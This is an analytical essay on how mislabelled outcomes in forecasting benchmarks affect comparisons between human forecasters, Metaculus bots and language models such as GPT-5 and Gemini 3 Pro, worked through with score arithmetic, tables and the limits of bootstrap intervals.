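Random label errors make it easier to find parity, meaning that two forecasters are statistically indistinguishable, because they shrink real differences and add noise. At plausible error rates this effect is small. Flipping 4% of labels shrinks a difference by 8%, ignoring the extra penalty for confident forecasts. The shortage of human forecasts matters much more. The intervals that Dominus gives imply that the gap between Cassi's system and the superforecasters has a standard error of about 0.012, so the test could detect a gap only if it was larger than about 0.024. Even the superforecasters' April lead of 0.020 would have been too small to detect if the leading AI system had a similar margin of error then.

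The institute also reported that 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions. All 17 comparisons use the same human scores, so they are not independent. If a wrong label made the superforecasters look worse than they were, it helped all 17 submissions.

Good Judgment's objection about the frozen baseline therefore raises more uncertainty than label errors do. Correcting a few labels could swap first and second place but could not show how well superforecasters would do in 2026 if they worked in teams and updated their forecasts. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would at least bring the baseline up to date.

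Good Judgment prefers a Financial Times test on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100% and the market put it in the low 90s. The Fed cut rates. Nobody disputes what the Fed decided, so these labels are about as reliable as labels can be. But the Fed has only eight scheduled meetings a year, and consecutive decisions are closely related, so such a test will stay small for a long time.

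### Professionals and bots on Metaculus

Metaculus's comparison is more sensitive to a single label because it uses logarithms. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the peer score as 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's. With two teams, this becomes

score = 100 × ln(a / b)

where a and b are the probabilities that the professionals and the bots gave to the recorded outcome. Suppose the professionals say 97% and the bots say 90%. If the label is YES, the professionals gain 100 × ln(0.97/0.90) ≈ 7.5 points. If it is NO, they lose 100 × ln(0.10/0.03) ≈ 120.4. A wrong label therefore moves the total by about 128 points, and the average over 100 questions by 1.3.

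| Professionals | Bots | Change in the average from one wrong label (100 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0.4 |
| 97% | 90% | 1.3 |
| 99% | 90% | 2.4 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 4.7 |

Metaculus limits yes/no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the last row shows the highest forecast it allows. Wilson reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. If there were about 100 shared questions, as in earlier seasons, a single wrong label like the one in any row of the table would erase that lead. So would a wrong label on a question where one team forecast 97.7% and the other 97%.

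The summer result would also have been inconclusive with perfect labels. The lead was 0.26 points, and the two-sided p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. A lead that small would become significant only with more than 50,000 questions of the same kind. A wrong label could only have changed the sign of the lead.

In spring 2026, the professionals led by 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −2.37 to 4.87. One wrong label on a question where the two sides forecast 97% and 90% could also account for that lead. Metaculus found that nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. But the ninth finished only 90 points ahead of the best bot, GreeneiBot2, so one such label could have reduced that count to eight.

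The professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. A more confident team can produce this pattern by often winning by a little and losing by a lot when it is wrong. Wrong labels can produce it too, because they make a confident team look badly wrong. To find out which happened, an auditor could start with the largest wins on both sides, since checking only the bots' wins would favour the professionals.

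Random errors also hurt the more confident team on average. Suppose each event in a set has a 97% chance of happening, and the professionals forecast 97% while the bots forecast 90%. With perfect labels, the professionals lead by an average of 3.7 points per question. Flipping 2% of labels at random cuts the lead to 1.2 points, and flipping about 3% eliminates it. Real question sets include many less certain events, where random flips do less damage.

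A resolver can also record the wrong number on a numeric question, for instance by confusing thousands with millions. Peer scores on these questions run from −408 to +408, so one wrong number could in theory move a 99-question average by eight points. The spring comparison included 21 continuous numeric questions, on which the bots led by 3.47 points.

The older results are much less sensitive to label errors. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20.03 points over 93 questions. Erasing that lead would take 15 wrong labels (16% of the total) at 97% and 90%, all in the professionals' favour. Label errors are therefore a poor explanation for the bots' progress since then, although they could easily have decided who came first in either 2026 season.

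### GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini

FutureSearch's comparison of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini uses far more questions. Bosse and colleagues gave both models the same research notes and asked each for a probability. On the 1,494 questions that were not annulled, GPT-5 scored 0.149 and GPT-5 Mini scored 0.155. When the researchers resampled the questions 10,000 times, GPT-5 had the better score in 99.1% of the samples.

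The human check found two flipped labels in 100, so 2% is a reasonable assumption for the flip rate. It means about 30 wrong labels in the full set. The effect depends on which model they helped:

- **If the errors are random**, they would on average shrink the lead by 4%, or about 0.0002, apart from any difference in how confident the two models are. With forecasts ten points apart, luck in which labels are wrong would usually move the lead by no more than 0.0015 in either direction.
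- **If all 30 errors favoured GPT-5**, and the forecasts were ten points apart, they would account for 0.004 of the lead of 0.006. With forecasts 15 points apart, they would account for all of it.

Applied to the resampling result, the same rough method used for the superforecasters implies that the two models' forecasts typically differed by about 13 points. The second case is therefore mathematically possible, but it requires nearly every error to favour the same model. There is no obvious reason for that to happen, since neither model resolved the questions and both read the same notes. GPT-5's lead is probably real, although rounding alone could put it anywhere from 0.005 to 0.007.

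### When the resolver is also a forecaster

Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first in the same test with a score of 0.134, 0.015 ahead of GPT-5. The three main resolvers also ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and the 1,368 labels on which they agreed received no other review before scoring. Any mistake that Gemini made both as forecaster and as resolver would therefore have improved its score.

The table shows how far Gemini's forecasts would have to differ from GPT-5's, on every question with a wrong label and always in the direction of the error, for wrong labels to explain the whole lead. The two higher error rates are the estimate from the human check and the top of its 95% interval. Both include missed annulments, which usually matter less than flipped labels, so the last two rows overstate the risk that errors explain the lead.

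| Assumed share of wrong labels | Number | Difference needed on each |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30 | 37 points |
| 4.9% | 73 | 15 points |
| 9.8% | 147 | 8 points |

Shared errors could easily have added a little to Gemini's lead, but they are unlikely to have created it. There was also less room for shared errors because Gemini 3 Pro came out after the research stage and made its forecasts from notes that GPT-5 had collected. If those notes relied on a misleading news story, both models read that story. Any advantage Gemini gained from shared errors would have to come from how it interprets rules and evidence, not from its own search habits.

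Rescoring every system with labels from a third developer's resolver would test whether shared errors explain Gemini's lead over GPT-5. If the lead stayed near 0.015, shared errors would not explain it, unless the new resolver made the same mistakes.

A more sensitive test would use only the questions whose labels turn out to be wrong. A person would settle every question on which the new resolver and the old label disagree, then compare the two models' original forecasts on those that were mislabelled. Without shared errors, Gemini's forecasts should be no closer to the wrong answers than GPT-5's, and slightly further away if Gemini is the better forecaster. With 40 wrong labels and forecasts that typically differ by 13 points, the test could distinguish from chance a result in which Gemini's forecasts were on average about four points closer to the wrong answers. A difference of that size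 would explain only about 0.002 of the lead, so the test could detect a problem much smaller than the one that matters. If the resolver and the old labels disagreed on 150 questions, settling them by hand would take about 33 hours.

### Missed events and the lean towards YES

All the models that Bosse and colleagues tested seemed to give probabilities that were too high. Their average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, but only 29.2% of the labels were YES. The resolvers tended to answer NO when they found no reports, which could produce the same pattern.

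For missed events to explain the whole difference, between 117 and 192 of the 1,058 NO labels would have to be wrong, and the resolvers would have to have missed between 21% and 31% of the events that happened. The human check found one false NO and one false YES, which cancel out in the overall share of YES labels. Even at the top of the 95% interval, about 5.4% of all labels would be false NOs. Correcting them would raise the share of YES to 34.6%, still below the lowest average forecast.

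Missed events therefore explain at most part of the lean, and perhaps none of it, unless the expert missed many of the same obscure events.

Bosse and colleagues noticed that another likely cause was the many questions asking whether an institution would act on an announcement within about three months. The answer was nearly always NO, because governments and bodies such as the EU move slowly. The agents that wrote the questions may have made a similar mistake. They were instructed to aim for questions with a forecast between 30% and 70%, and to adjust numerical thresholds until the outcome was as uncertain as possible. A set that met this target would normally have more than 29% YES answers.

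### What bootstrap intervals leave out

Dominus uses a bootstrap to measure uncertainty, as do Bosse and colleagues. A program draws questions at random from the scored set, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size, then recalculates the scores. It does this thousands of times. The spread in the results shows how much the comparison depends on which questions happened to be in the test.

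Each question keeps its stored label in every resample. If 30 of the 1,494 labels wrongly favour GPT-5, a resample will also contain 30 such labels on average, and the interval will be centred on the inflated lead. The 99.1% figure therefore means that GPT-5 would almost certainly win on another set of similar questions labelled in the same way. It does not account for systematic labelling errors. The interval that Metaculus calculates from the t-distribution has the same limitation.

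A bootstrap interval partly accounts for independent random resolution errors, because they make scores vary more from question to question, which widens the interval. But the bootstrap doesn't correct the errors' average effect on scores, such as the extra penalty for confident forecasters.

If a share e of labels is wrong, all in the same direction, and the two forecasts differ by d on those questions, the gap between the Brier scores shifts by 2ed, regardless of the number of questions. The table uses the forecasts from earlier and assumes that 2% of labels are wrong in the same direction.

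| Comparison | Standard error from sampling | Shift from wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters and the market | 0.0086 | 0.004 |
| Professionals and bots, summer 2026 | About 3.2 points | About 2.6 points |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini | 0.0025 | 0.004 |

Sampling error is a larger problem than wrong labels for the superforecasters and, by a smaller margin, for the Metaculus teams, while wrong labels matter more for the two OpenAI models. With the variation seen in FutureSearch's data, the two sources of error are equal at about 600 questions. Quadrupling FutureSearch's question set would halve the standard error to about 0.0013 but leave the shift from wrong labels at 0.004. Beyond a certain size, a benchmark builder therefore gains more from checking labels than from adding questions.

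A benchmark builder can show the uncertainty from both sampling and label errors by widening the sampling interval at each end by the largest shift from label errors that seems plausible. From sampling alone, the 95% interval for GPT-5's lead over GPT-5 Mini runs from about 0.001 to 0.011. If up to 2% of labels could be wrong in either model's favour, the interval widens to about −0.003 to 0.015 and no longer excludes a tie.
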